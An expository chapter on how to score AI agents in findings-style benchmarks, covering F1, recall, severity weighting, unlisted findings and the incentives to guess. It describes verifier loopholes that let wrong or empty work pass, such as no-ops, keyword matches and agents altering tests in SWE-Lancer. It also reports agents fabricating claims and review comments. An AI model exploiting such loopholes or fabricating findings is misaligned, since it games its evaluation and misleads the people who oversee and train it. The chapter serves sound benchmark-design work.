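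The next table shows results for four of the ten systems tested at launch. The partially correct share is 100% minus the three published shares.

| System | Fully correct | Partially correct | With extraneous answers | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |
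| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 71.0% |

For all ten systems, partially correct responses were more common than complete lists with extra answers. Many agents stopped too early. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data it needed on airport delays, could not open it, and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same data but went on to other sources and got part of the answer.

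A limited search budget also produces incomplete lists. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) grades the same questions all or nothing. With one search provider, Claude Opus 5 gave complete and correct lists 34.8% of the time with a single search turn, 58.0% with up to five and 77.0% with up to 25. In another run, an agent had to find the universities that appeared in three different rankings. It never searched separately for one of the rankings, and it named Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. Its recall was 2/5 and its F1 4/7, but OpenRouter's grader gave it zero, the same score as for finding none of them.

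Gupta and colleagues call the opposite failure hedging, when an agent adds doubtful answers in the hope of covering the right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku and the Gemini agent were about equally likely to add something wrong to a complete list. Among responses that contained every correct item, 12.9% of Claude's and 13.5% of Gemini's also had extra answers. Such responses form the extraneous class, which made up only 1.9% of all Claude's responses, against 10.3% of Gemini's, because Claude rarely found every correct item.

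At launch, the Gemini agent had an F1 of 81.9 but was fully correct on only 66.1% of the questions. Scores have risen since then. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* lists scores of 92.6 to 95.3 for the four models with a *DeepSearchQA* result. These are probably F1 scores, since F1 is the benchmark's main measure. The best result in OpenRouter's all-or-nothing tests is lower, at 77.0%, or 574 complete answers out of 745. Some of the difference is because OpenRouter's agents couldn't open full web pages.

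### Weighting by severity

*DeepSearchQA* counts every item in a list equally, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that later versions could distinguish core answers from peripheral ones. That distinction matters more for lists of flaws than for lists of countries. If audited code has two critical flaws and 18 minor ones, an agent that finds all the minor flaws but neither critical one has a recall of 0.90.

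Severity weights make a missed serious finding lower the score more than a missed minor one. Weighted recall is the same weighted average that *ClawForge* uses, but taken over reference findings instead of checks. With a weight of 10 for each critical flaw and 1 for each minor one, the agent's recall falls to 18/38, or 0.47.

In the outage report, the engineers might give the checkout service and the payment gateway a weight of 5, the search index 2 and the backup job 1. If each paired finding earns full credit, recall rises from 0.75 to 12/13, or 0.92, because the agent missed only the least important fault. But if the backups might contain the only spare copy of the shop's orders, the engineers could give the backup job a weight of 5, and recall would be 12/17, or 0.71. They should agree on the weights before they see any submissions, so that they can't choose weights to excuse whatever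 a favored agent missed.

Precision is harder to weight because a reported finding that matches nothing in the reference, such as the blocked mail queue, has no weight. The verifier could use the severity stated by the agent, but an agent could then protect its score by labeling every doubtful finding as minor. A simple solution is to weight recall and leave precision unweighted.

A designer can also avoid weights by reporting recall separately for each severity level. In the audit, that would be 0 of 2 critical flaws and 18 of 18 minor ones, which is more informative than either 0.90 or 0.47.

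### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark also has to combine results from many tasks. It can score each task and take the mean, or pool the findings from all tasks and calculate one score.

Pooling rows across tasks gives large tasks more influence. Besides the concert task, Wong and colleagues describe one about admission to 16 universities. An agent that got every concert right and every university wrong would have a pooled row-level recall of 533/549, or 97%, but a mean recall of 50% across the two tasks.

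*MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation results, shows how much the choice between pooled and mean F1 can matter. Its judge raises an alert when a result doesn't fit the query, and the ground truth is a set of human alerts. Over 466 results from 21 queries, the pooled F1 was 0.831 and the mean F1 per query was 0.597. The developers use the pooled score as their main measure because each result needs one review decision, whichever query it came from. The mean suits a benchmark of outage reports better, because each report goes to an engineer who needs that report to be good.

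Averaging per task raises a further problem, because the mean of the tasks' F1 scores usually differs from the F1 calculated from mean precision and mean recall. Suppose an agent does two tasks:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Second task | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The mean F1 across the two tasks is 0.33, but the F1 calculated from mean precision (0.60) and mean recall (0.60) is 0.60. The agent did badly on both tasks, with low recall on one and low precision on the other, and averaging precision and recall first hides this. The F1 of the means is always at least as high as the mean F1, and the two are equal only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same on every task.

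*SearchOS-V1* shows a similar gap for ReAct. ReAct's mean precision of 82.9 and mean recall of 70.2 would give an F1 of 76.0, but Zhang and colleagues report 72.9. They report the best of three runs, which may explain part of the gap if the best precision and the best recall came from different runs. The choice of formula also changes *SearchOS*'s lead over ReAct, which is 7.4 points in the reported F1 and about 5.7 if F1 is calculated from the means.

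Averaging per-task F1 scores is better when each task matters on its own, and *DeepSearchQA* ranks systems this way. Papers should state the formula, because a label such as "macro-F1" could describe either calculation. *Traverse* (2026) uses that label for its search agent's results on *DeepSearchQA*.

### When the right answer is an empty list

If an engineer asks the agent to check the shop on a day when everything works, the correct report is an empty list. Recall is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent submits nothing, precision and F1 are undefined too, so the designer has to choose a score.

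*MOSS* gives zero to every query without a human alert, even if the judge also raised no alert. The paper calls this convention conservative, and it helps explain the low mean. Each of the 21 queries can add almost 0.05 to the mean. If the judge had correctly raised no alert on five of them, scoring those as 1 would raise the mean from 0.597 to about 0.835, slightly above the pooled score.

Giving zero for a correct empty list is hard to defend when the score is meant to rank or train agents, because an agent can never succeed on a healthy system. A fairer convention gives 1 if the agent submits an empty list and 0 if it reports anything. This is still coarse, since an agent scores 0 whether it reports one spurious finding or fifty. For partial credit, a designer could use 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of submitted findings, so that one spurious finding scores 0.50 and four score 0.20.

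The verifier also needs to distinguish an empty answer from a failed run. OpenRouter gives zero to any empty response without calling the judge, and the *DeepSearchQA* judge's instructions are to return no grade if the reference is empty. Those rules suit questions that always have an answer, but they would have to change for outage reports. The task could require an agent that finds no outages to return an explicit empty list and state which components it checked. The verifier could then give 1 for that list and 0 if the agent crashed or returned nothing.

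An agent that always submits an empty list would score 0.20 on a benchmark where a fifth of the systems are healthy. It is therefore safer to report two separate figures, the share of healthy systems on which the agent correctly reported no faults and its recall on the systems that had faults.

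## What happens to findings that are not in the ground truth?

Suppose an agent's outage report lists a blocked mail queue that the ground truth doesn't mention. The finding may be spurious, but the engineers who wrote the ground truth may also have missed a real blockage, or left it out because it affected no customers. Some findings seem to be missing from the ground truth only because the agent described a listed fault in words the verifier didn't recognize. A verifier that only compares the two lists cannot distinguish these cases.

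The designer therefore has to choose a rule, and the choice changes the score. The table uses the half-credit rule, which gives the other four entries a total credit of 2.

| What the designer does with the mail queue entry | Credit | Submitted findings | Reference findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4/8, or 0.50 |
| Counts it as wrong | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4/9, or 0.44 |
| Confirms it and adds it to the ground truth | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6/10, or 0.60 |

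Adding the mail queue to the ground truth affects every other agent's score too. An agent that submitted the same report without the mail queue would drop from 0.50 to 0.44, because there are now five faults to find. The designer has to rescore all the agents after any such change.

### Ignoring unlisted findings

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 serious vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The vulnerabilities come from 40 audits, most of them public competitions. In detect mode, an agent audits the code and earns credit for each known vulnerability it reports. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a language model does the matching and the score is based on recall alone, so findings outside the known set do not affect it.

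When an agent reports an issue that is not in the ground truth, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether human auditors missed a real vulnerability or the agent raised a false alarm. It therefore ignores the issue to avoid penalizing a real discovery. But this means an agent that reported every conceivable flaw would get a perfect score.

Extra guesses would not have lowered the scores of the agents in OpenAI's tests, but the agents did not exploit this, and some stopped after finding a single issue. Recall alone may be good enough for comparing agents not trained on the scoring rule, but it would be a poor training reward.

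Evaluators who use recall alone should at least publish the number of findings. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers find more problems in another agent's code when they can consult a record of how that agent worked. They measured recall, the share of 882 reference comments that the reviewers recovered, and note that this does not measure whether every comment is correct. Mean recall was 23.0% when reviewers had only the code, and 30.4% when they also drew up a list of questions from the record.

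Published counts over six combinations of coding model and review program show that the reviewers recovered 34% more reference comments with the record than without it (574 versus 428). They wrote less than 3% more comments in total (1,994 versus 1,945), so the gain did not come simply from writing more.

### Counting unlisted findings as wrong

The opposite rule treats every unlisted finding as a mistake. It seems safest when the designer has planted the errors and knows where they are. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model reviews work better than the model that wrote it. The study used 30 pieces of work written by an AI model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. The original model and three others reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

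Precision ranged from 21.0% to 35.1% across the ten review conditions, so about 65% to 79% of the findings counted as wrong. The share that was actually wrong is probably lower, because the ground truth contains only the planted errors and nobody listed what else was wrong with the 30 pieces. As Song acknowledges, a reviewer therefore loses precision when it correctly reports a defect that was there before the errors were planted.

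Some of the unmatched findings look spurious. The three outside models produced 1,995 unmatched findings, and a keyword search suggested that 187 of these reflected gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in the work did not exist. Other unmatched findings may be correct comments that the matcher failed to recognize. The matcher relies partly on keywords from a Korean ground truth, and in one run, 20 of the 30 reviews in one condition were in English. Each such miss lowers both recall and precision.

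This rule would do little harm to a ranking if it lowered every reviewer's precision equally. But good reviewers find more of the real defects that nobody listed. Suppose that a tutorial has five planted errors and four older ones:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Older errors found | Spurious findings | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7, or 0.29 | 5/7, or 0.71 |
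| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2/5, or 0.40 | 2/5, or 0.40 |

The weak reviewer has higher measured precision even though a larger share of its findings is wrong. Song's results could reflect a similar effect. When the models saw the original request, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside models, had the highest precision (35.1%) and the lowest recall (20.0%). GPT-5.4 had lower precision (28.6%) and higher recall (38.4%) in the same condition. GPT-5.4 may have guessed more or found more defects that nobody planted.

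A designer can reduce this problem by having several reviewers examine the work before planting defects in it. The designer can then repair any real defects they find or add them to the ground truth.

### Sorting unlisted findings

A judge can also sort unlisted findings by whether they look reasonable. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The ground truth is the comments that human engineers wrote when reviewing those changes. Human reviewers don't mention everything, so the judge gives each AI comment one of three labels.

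| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | It raises the same underlying issue as a human comment |
| Plausible | It is correct about the visible code, but no human comment raises it |
| Fabricated | It refers to code that the reviewer did not have, or makes a false claim |

The score for a pull request is

$$s = 0.40r + 0.25p + 0.15a + 0.10q + 0.05e - 0.25h - 0.15d - 0.10x$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *r* is recall, *p* is precision, *a* measures how closely the matched comments agree in meaning, *q* measures how easily a developer could act on them, and *e* is the confirmed share of all comments. The penalties are for the fabricated share *h*, for repetition *d*, and for an excess of plausible comments *x*. The last penalty applies only when more than 70% of the comments are plausible, which discourages an agent from padding its review with safe remarks.

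A plausible comment still lowers the score. For example, if a review has two confirmed and two plausible comments, and precision counts only confirmed ones, adding another plausible comment lowers both *p* and *e* from 0.5 to 0.4, and the score falls by 0.03. Adding a fabricated comment instead also raises *h* from 0 to 0.2, and the score falls by 0.08.

Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests. The average share of comments that were fabricated ranged from 19.3% for GPT-4o to 41.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same recall when they saw only the proposed change, finding 30.6% and 29.7% of the issues that people had raised. But 34.6% of Haiku's comments were fabricated, compared with 22.7% of Sonnet's. Recall alone would not show that a developer would waste less time on Sonnet's reviews.

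The judge's labels are not fully reliable. In a blind check of 30 comments, ten for each label, 25 of the judge's labels matched those obtained by applying the written criteria independently. A second judge agreed with the first on 78.7% of 127 comments. Given this disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models' fabricated shares means little, though the gap between GPT-4o and Llama is probably real.

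### Checking unlisted findings independently

The most informative method is to investigate unlisted findings, or a sample of them. Paina and colleagues did this for *PROBE*, in which a filter and a judge match agents' findings to bugs that maintainers later fixed. None of the ten models had a precision above 8.1%, which, taken alone, would mean that more than nine in ten findings were false alarms.

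A panel of AI judges reviewed 100 findings from each of nine models. Each judge had access to the code and was told to demonstrate the bug on realistic input. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every finding, and if they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it too. If those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive and did not count. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no reference bug.

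The panel also confirmed 96% of the findings that did match. Maintainers had fixed those bugs, so nearly all of them should be real, and the result suggests that the panel rarely rejects a real bug. To check whether it also accepts false ones, the researchers graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts. Both the researchers and the panel reached a conclusion on 131 findings, and they agreed on 93% of those. The researchers, the panel or both could not settle the other 49, more than a quarter of the sample, so the 84% applies only to findings that could be settled.

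The low precision is mostly due to an incomplete reference. Maintainers fixed 2,457 of the bugs within 18 months and were still fixing others when that period ended. Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of repair that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. An agent that reported exactly the bugs fixed within five or ten years would have a measured precision between 26% (2,457 of 9,400) and 47% (2,457 of 5,200).

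Low precision still gave some warning of low validity. Three of the four models with the lowest precision had validity rates between 64% and 73%, while the other models had rates between 89% and 95%. Validity is the share of findings that describe real bugs, and precision is the share that describe bugs the maintainers chose to fix. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of repair, more than two thirds of the valid bugs in the agents' reports would remain unfixed for at least ten years. A developer with little time may reasonably care more about precision.

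Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR-Bench*, planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and let agents explore each application through its screen, with up to 300 actions. The main measure is recall because the applications could contain other bugs. For five agents, Wang and colleagues also audited 20 reports that matched no planted defect, half from real open-source projects and half from imitations of commercial products. They replayed the agent's actions on the application with and without the planted defects and inspected the source code.

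The last column below combines the two results to estimate how many of each agent's reports were valid.

| Model and scaffold | Reports matching a planted defect | Valid reports among 20 unmatched | Estimated valid share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 31.2% | 11 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code | 12.5% | 8 | 48% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, simple scaffold | 5.6% | 4 | 24% |
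| Qwen3.7-Plus, simple scaffold | 7.3% | 2 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, simple scaffold | 10.0% | 1 | 15% |

The agent in the top row is about three times as reliable as the one in the bottom row by measured precision, and nearly five times as reliable by the estimated valid share. Counting unlisted findings as wrong therefore understated the best agent's lead, much as a strict string comparator does.

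These estimates are rough because they rest on only 20 reports per agent. The valid share of Opus's unmatched reports could plausibly be from 34% to 74%, which puts its overall figure between about 55% and 82%. The results also differed greatly by kind of application, with eight of Opus's ten unmatched reports valid on the imitations but only three of ten on the real projects. If one kind of application produced most of the unmatched reports, the estimate should give that kind more weight.

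The result for the imitations is also relevant to Song's study, because AI wrote both these applications and the 30 pieces in that study. AI-written work may contain many real defects besides those a designer plants.

### Pooling

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced the same problem decades ago. A collection may hold hundreds of thousands of documents, too many for people to judge each one for every query. The Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, deals with this by pooling. The organizers take the highest-ranked documents from each participating system, often the first 100, and merge them into one pool. People then judge every document in the pool, and the usual scoring methods count any document outside it as irrelevant.

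A pool is fair to the systems that contributed to it but can be unfair to later ones. If a new system finds relevant documents that no earlier system found, nobody has judged them, so they count as irrelevant. Researchers test for this by removing the documents that only one system contributed, rescoring that system and measuring how far its score falls. They have also developed measures, such as bpref, that use only judged documents.

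Lists of code defects have similar gaps. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. Each time someone independently recompiled the list, they found real issues that the previous attempt had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion. Another 41 concerns, each raised by at least three AI review tools, were not on the list. Six of the listed issues were missed by all 20 tools, so a pool built only from tools' findings would have lacked them. Human experts therefore still need to contribute.

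Zhang and colleagues use a second measure that needs no list. They count a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer then acts on it, which lets them score hundreds of thousands of pull requests. Across 11 tools, this measure of precision correlated at 0.69 with experts' judgments of whether the comments were accurate. But a developer may ignore a correct suggestion for lack of time. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, and the default filters exclude these.

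For the outage task, the designer could collect the unlisted findings from several agents, merge the repeats and ask an engineer to judge each one once. Agreement between agents can't replace the engineer's judgment. In *PROBE*, different agents reported similar kinds of bugs, which differed from the kinds that maintainers fixed. Errors such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Agents with the same habits may also make the same mistakes, so three agents reporting a blocked mail queue is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

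### Claims without evidence

An agent can also make a claim it has no grounds for, whether or not the claim is true. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate a web browser. It checks what the agent reports against screenshots from the run and sorts the claims into five categories.

| Category | Example | Verdict |
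|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A screenshot shows a booking calendar, and the agent reports that there is no booking system | Failure |
| Fabrication | The agent states a price that appears in no screenshot | Failure |
| Omission | The agent names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions | Failure |
| Supported inference from absence | No page shows a way to book, and the agent reports that online booking is unavailable | Success |
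| Visual confirmation | The agent finds suitable doctors without explaining why they qualify, but the screenshots confirm it | Success |

Contradictions can be hard to spot. One agent summarized a research paper and reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the figure in the abstract on its screen was 2.8%. A contradiction conflicts with the available evidence, whereas a fabrication has no evidence behind it and could be true by luck. In Kumar's scheme, however, a "fabricated" comment can be one that the code plainly contradicts, so "unsupported claim" is a better term for a claim without evidence.

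The hockey example shows why a correct answer may still lose credit. An agent that checks only one division will be right if the best team happens to be in it, but the same procedure would give a wrong answer whenever the other division had the better team. Full credit would overstate the agent's reliability and, in training, reward it for stopping early. A user relying on the answer also can't tell whether the agent checked it or made a lucky guess.

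People often overlook missing evidence. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues at first gave credit to an agent that listed the services available at several parcel pickup points. The services sounded plausible, but none appeared in the screenshots. The annotator realized that "likely true" background knowledge had filled the gaps.

A language model acting as the judge can make the same mistake. If it sees the agent's claims and the screenshots together, it may use the screenshots to justify claims that the agent had no basis for. The verifier therefore scores each requirement twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection.

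In a findings task, a verifier that only compares the agent's list with the reference list will miss unsupported claims that happen to be right. Suppose the agent never opened the payment gateway's logs and wrote "expired certificate" because certificates often expire. The entry matches the reference and earns the same credit as a careful diagnosis. The designer can prevent this by requiring each finding to cite a log line and having the verifier check that the line exists and supports the stated cause.

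One argument against withholding credit is that the engineer can fix the gateway whether or not the agent had good grounds. An agent may also know something from general knowledge that it doesn't need to look up, and a strict evidence rule can reject a sound finding because a citation is missing. Scoring correctness and evidence separately avoids most of these problems, because a reader can see how many of the correct findings had support. For training, where the reward has to be a single number, withholding at least some credit from unsupported findings is probably safer.

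### When does a guess pay?

The scoring rule determines how sure an agent should be before it submits a finding. If the score measures only recall, a correct guess raises it and a wrong one doesn't lower it, so every guess is worth submitting, however unsure the agent is.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about single questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If two hypothetical models know the same things, the one that always guesses will therefore outscore the one that admits when it is unsure, so developers who optimize for such benchmarks will favor models that guess. In one of their tests, a model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance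 of being right, so it still has a higher expected score than a blank.

Leaving a finding out of a list is like answering "I don't know". Recall gives no credit for either an omitted finding or a spurious one, so it also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main benchmarks' scoring instead of adding separate hallucination tests, because a few extra tests would not outweigh all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

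F1 does penalize wrong guesses, but less than one might expect. F1 is 2*c*/(*s* + *r*), where *c* is the total credit and *s* and *r* are the numbers of submitted and reference findings. Suppose the agent adds a guess that has a chance *p* of matching a reference finding it has not yet found, and that a match earns full credit. On average, the guess adds *p* to the credit, and it always adds 1 to the number of submitted findings. It therefore raises the expected score if

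$$\frac{2(c+p)}{s+r+1} > \frac{2c}{s+r}$$

Multiplying out and simplifying gives

$$p > \frac{c}{s+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. If every paired finding gets full credit, the outage report has an F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. One more correct finding would raise this to 8/10, and one more wrong finding would lower it to 6/10, so a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right leaves the expected F1 unchanged.

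An agent with a low score should therefore guess more freely than one with a high score. In *PROBE*, GPT-5.6 Luna submitted 2,027 findings at its lowest reasoning effort and 6,636 at its highest. It found about 295 more bugs at the highest effort, or 6.4 for every 100 extra findings, raising its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%. Its F1 also rose, from 5.8% to 10.1%, because this yield was above the break-even rate, which was 2.9% at the lowest effort and 5.1% at the highest.

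The break-even chance never exceeds one half, so F1 rewards any new finding that is more likely right than wrong, even when a false alarm would do serious harm. A designer can raise the break-even chance by using F-beta, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight when beta is less than 1. The break-even chance is then the current score divided by 1 + β². With a beta of 0.5 and a score of 0.67, it is 0.53, compared with 0.33 under F1.

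These calculations all use the chance that a finding matches the ground truth, which can be much lower than the chance that it is true. The findings in *PROBE* were usually real bugs, but only about 7% matched the reference. If an agent had an F1 of 0.50, another finding would need more than a 25% chance of matching to raise its expected score. An agent trained on that score would learn to leave out bugs that are almost certainly real but unlikely to be fixed by maintainers.

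A fixed penalty gives the designer direct control. Suppose a correct finding earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an omitted one earns nothing. A guess with a chance *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Scoring rule | A new finding pays if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0 |
| F1, when the current score is 0.10 | 0.05 |
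| F1, when the current score is 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 point for right, minus 1/4 for wrong | 0.20 |
| 1 point for right, minus 1 for wrong | 0.50 |
| 1 point for right, minus 3 for wrong | 0.75 |
| Precision alone, when the current score is 0.75 | 0.75 |

The designer can base the penalty on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the benefit of a correct finding. If a correct finding saves an engineer 40 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10, the penalty should be 1/4 of the credit for a correct finding, and the agent should submit anything with more than a one-in-five chance of being correct. If each false alarm makes the shop stop taking payments for an hour, the penalty should be far higher. Unlike F1, this rule sets the same threshold for every finding, regardless of what else is in the report. The designer can state the rule in the task so that the agent knows when to leave a finding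 out.

The penalty should apply only to spurious findings, but the verifier often can't identify them. For the mail queue, an engineer can check the unlisted findings. When there are thousands, an evaluator can check a random sample from each agent and estimate the total penalty. With large samples, the estimate is accurate enough for comparing agents, but it is too noisy to use as the reward for a single training run.

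A minimum score of zero can also cancel the penalty. If people had raised four issues, the earlier review with two confirmed and two plausible comments would gain about 0.13 under Kumar's formula from another confirmed comment and lose 0.08 from a fabricated one. Adding a comment that will be judged either confirmed or fabricated therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being confirmed is above 38%. But scores can't go below zero, and the models' averages were only 0.08 to 0.15, so some reviews probably scored zero. A review whose penalties already outweigh its credit loses nothing from another fabricated comment. The penalty works in such cases only if an individual review's score can be negative.

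## How does wrong work earn credit?

A verifier with a complete ground truth can still give credit to wrong work when it checks something easier than what the task requires. The table shows five common defects, each in an invented verifier for the shop outage.

| Defect | What the verifier does | Wrong work that gets full credit |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement that nobody checks | It checks that each onset is a valid time, but not that it is the right one | The right components and causes, with 00:00 as every onset |
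| Totals compared instead of records | It counts how often each component and each cause appears | The right components and causes, wrongly combined |
| A value searched for anywhere in the text | It looks for the words "expired certificate" | "We ruled out an expired certificate" |
| Precision computed only over true items | It drops unlisted findings before calculating precision | Four correct findings among a hundred spurious ones |
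| An expected state that already holds | It checks that the customer database is unchanged | No work at all |

All five occur in real verifiers. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of several benchmarks for *Veritas*, including Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task. Its program for an option-pricing task never checks the required exercise boundary, the asset price at which early exercise becomes worthwhile. Missing or ineffective checks also caused most of the failures in Scale AI's test with falsified documents.

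Designers sometimes check only the form of an answer because they don't know the right one. In a task from TB-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasound signals. A coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only whether the program returned a point on the plate. That verifier accepted the task's placeholder program, which always returns the center. *Veritas* produced a better verifier by simulating damage at three known points and requiring the program to locate each within 3 cm.

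A verifier can miss wrong records if it compares only totals, a tempting shortcut when the output has thousands of records. One Agents' Last Exam program grades a data-processing task by five totals and never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction goes to an "unknown customer". Pairing the records by transaction number and comparing the customer field would catch this.

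Searching for a value anywhere in the text gives credit for mentioning something, whether or not the agent did it. Another program grades a statistical analysis by searching the agent's script for five patterns without running it, and it passed a submission whose survival times were random numbers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defect in CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents attack websites. To detect one type of attack, the verifier looked for a certain command in the database log, but a command can appear there without having run. This defect raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

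Precision computed only over true items is harder to spot, because the code still reports a number called precision. One gene-expression grader has this defect, so false genes don't lower the agent's score. Suppose the outage verifier had it too, and an agent submitted 40 findings, including all four reference findings. The verifier would keep only those four and report a precision of 4/4 and an F1 of 1. The correct precision is 4/40, or 0.10, and the correct F1 is 8/44, or 0.18.

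A no-op, a test submission in which the agent does nothing, can pass when the correct outcome is no change. In τ-bench, agents act as customer-service staff, and some customers make requests the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the verifier checks that the database hasn't changed. They make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that always returns an empty response scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The verifier should also require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't allowed.

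### How common are these defects?

Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they verified outcomes, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without having the ability the task was meant to test. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

KernelBench, in which models write code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it tested each program on random numbers without varying the shape or memory layout of the data. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could score 100% without completing any job because they could alter the tests. The checklist also revealed errors that lowered scores. Websites used in the browser section of OSWorld had changed since the benchmark's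 release, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

The *Veritas* audit found that such defects were still common in 2026. Zhang and colleagues confirmed each result in the table by running submissions through the official verifier.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
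| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss; on 24 others a no-op passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to an incomplete patch |

τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. For each airline and banking task, the researchers started from the reference sequence of actions and altered it automatically. Removing a step or slightly changing a value made a near-miss, a submission that falls just short of a correct one. Adding a harmless step, such as an extra database lookup, made an equivalent, which should still pass.

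The verifier correctly judged every altered submission on 89 tasks. On the 33 with a confirmed near-miss, it caught an average of 53% of each task's near-misses, so an agent that skipped one step had roughly an even chance of full marks. All 24 tasks with the no-op problem are airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of them the verifier checks only the database, so the no-op gets full marks. The verifier did not reject an equivalent submission on any task, so all its confirmed errors were false accepts.

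DeepSWE consists of long programming tasks with hand-written tests, which Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest official verifiers they examined. They removed one block of changed lines at a time from each reference patch. On 36 tasks, at least one shortened patch still got full marks. When they removed single lines instead, this happened on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Some of the missing blocks may have been inessential too, so the audit does not prove that 36 tasks accept a broken program.

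For Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues used an AI agent to read about 43,000 lines of grading code. It reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute each of them from the code, with any doubt counting as a refutation, and 158 survived. The researchers then ran test submissions for 70 of these. Thirty-six scored as predicted, two did not and one failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup.

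The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks. Including the suspected defects that survived refutation but that nobody could confirm would raise the number to 62. The true number is probably well above 27, since 36 of the 38 conclusive tests confirmed the defect. Most of the 158 suspected defects that survived refutation favor the agent, with 91 making the program too lenient and 19 leaving out a required check. Another 29 made the program too strict, including one that gave zero to standard commands for a job scheduler.

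The audits count tasks on which wrong work can pass. They don't measure how often agents submit such work, so we can't use them to estimate how much any published score is inflated.

### Which fixes help most?

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find its faults. For each of three kinds of answer, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one, then gave both the same wrong submissions. The faulty verifiers accepted 83.2% of wrong math answers, 86.9% of wrong JSON tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. These rates don't measure how often ordinary verifiers fail, because Ray built the faulty ones for the test and chose wrong answers that matched their faults.

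The more useful result comes from fixing the faulty verifiers one step at a time.

| Answer | Fix, in order | Wrong answers still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math | None: the verifier takes the first number anywhere | 83.3% |
| | Require a marked final answer | 23.3% |
| | Reject contradictory answers | 23.3% |
| | Tighten the numerical tolerance | 0% |
| Tool call | None: the verifier checks only that the required fields exist | 87.4% |
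| | Check the tool's name | 74.8% |
| | Check the values | 37.4% |
| | Reject extra fields | 24.8% |
| | Reject repeated fields | 12.4% |
| | Require a single JSON object and nothing else | 0% |
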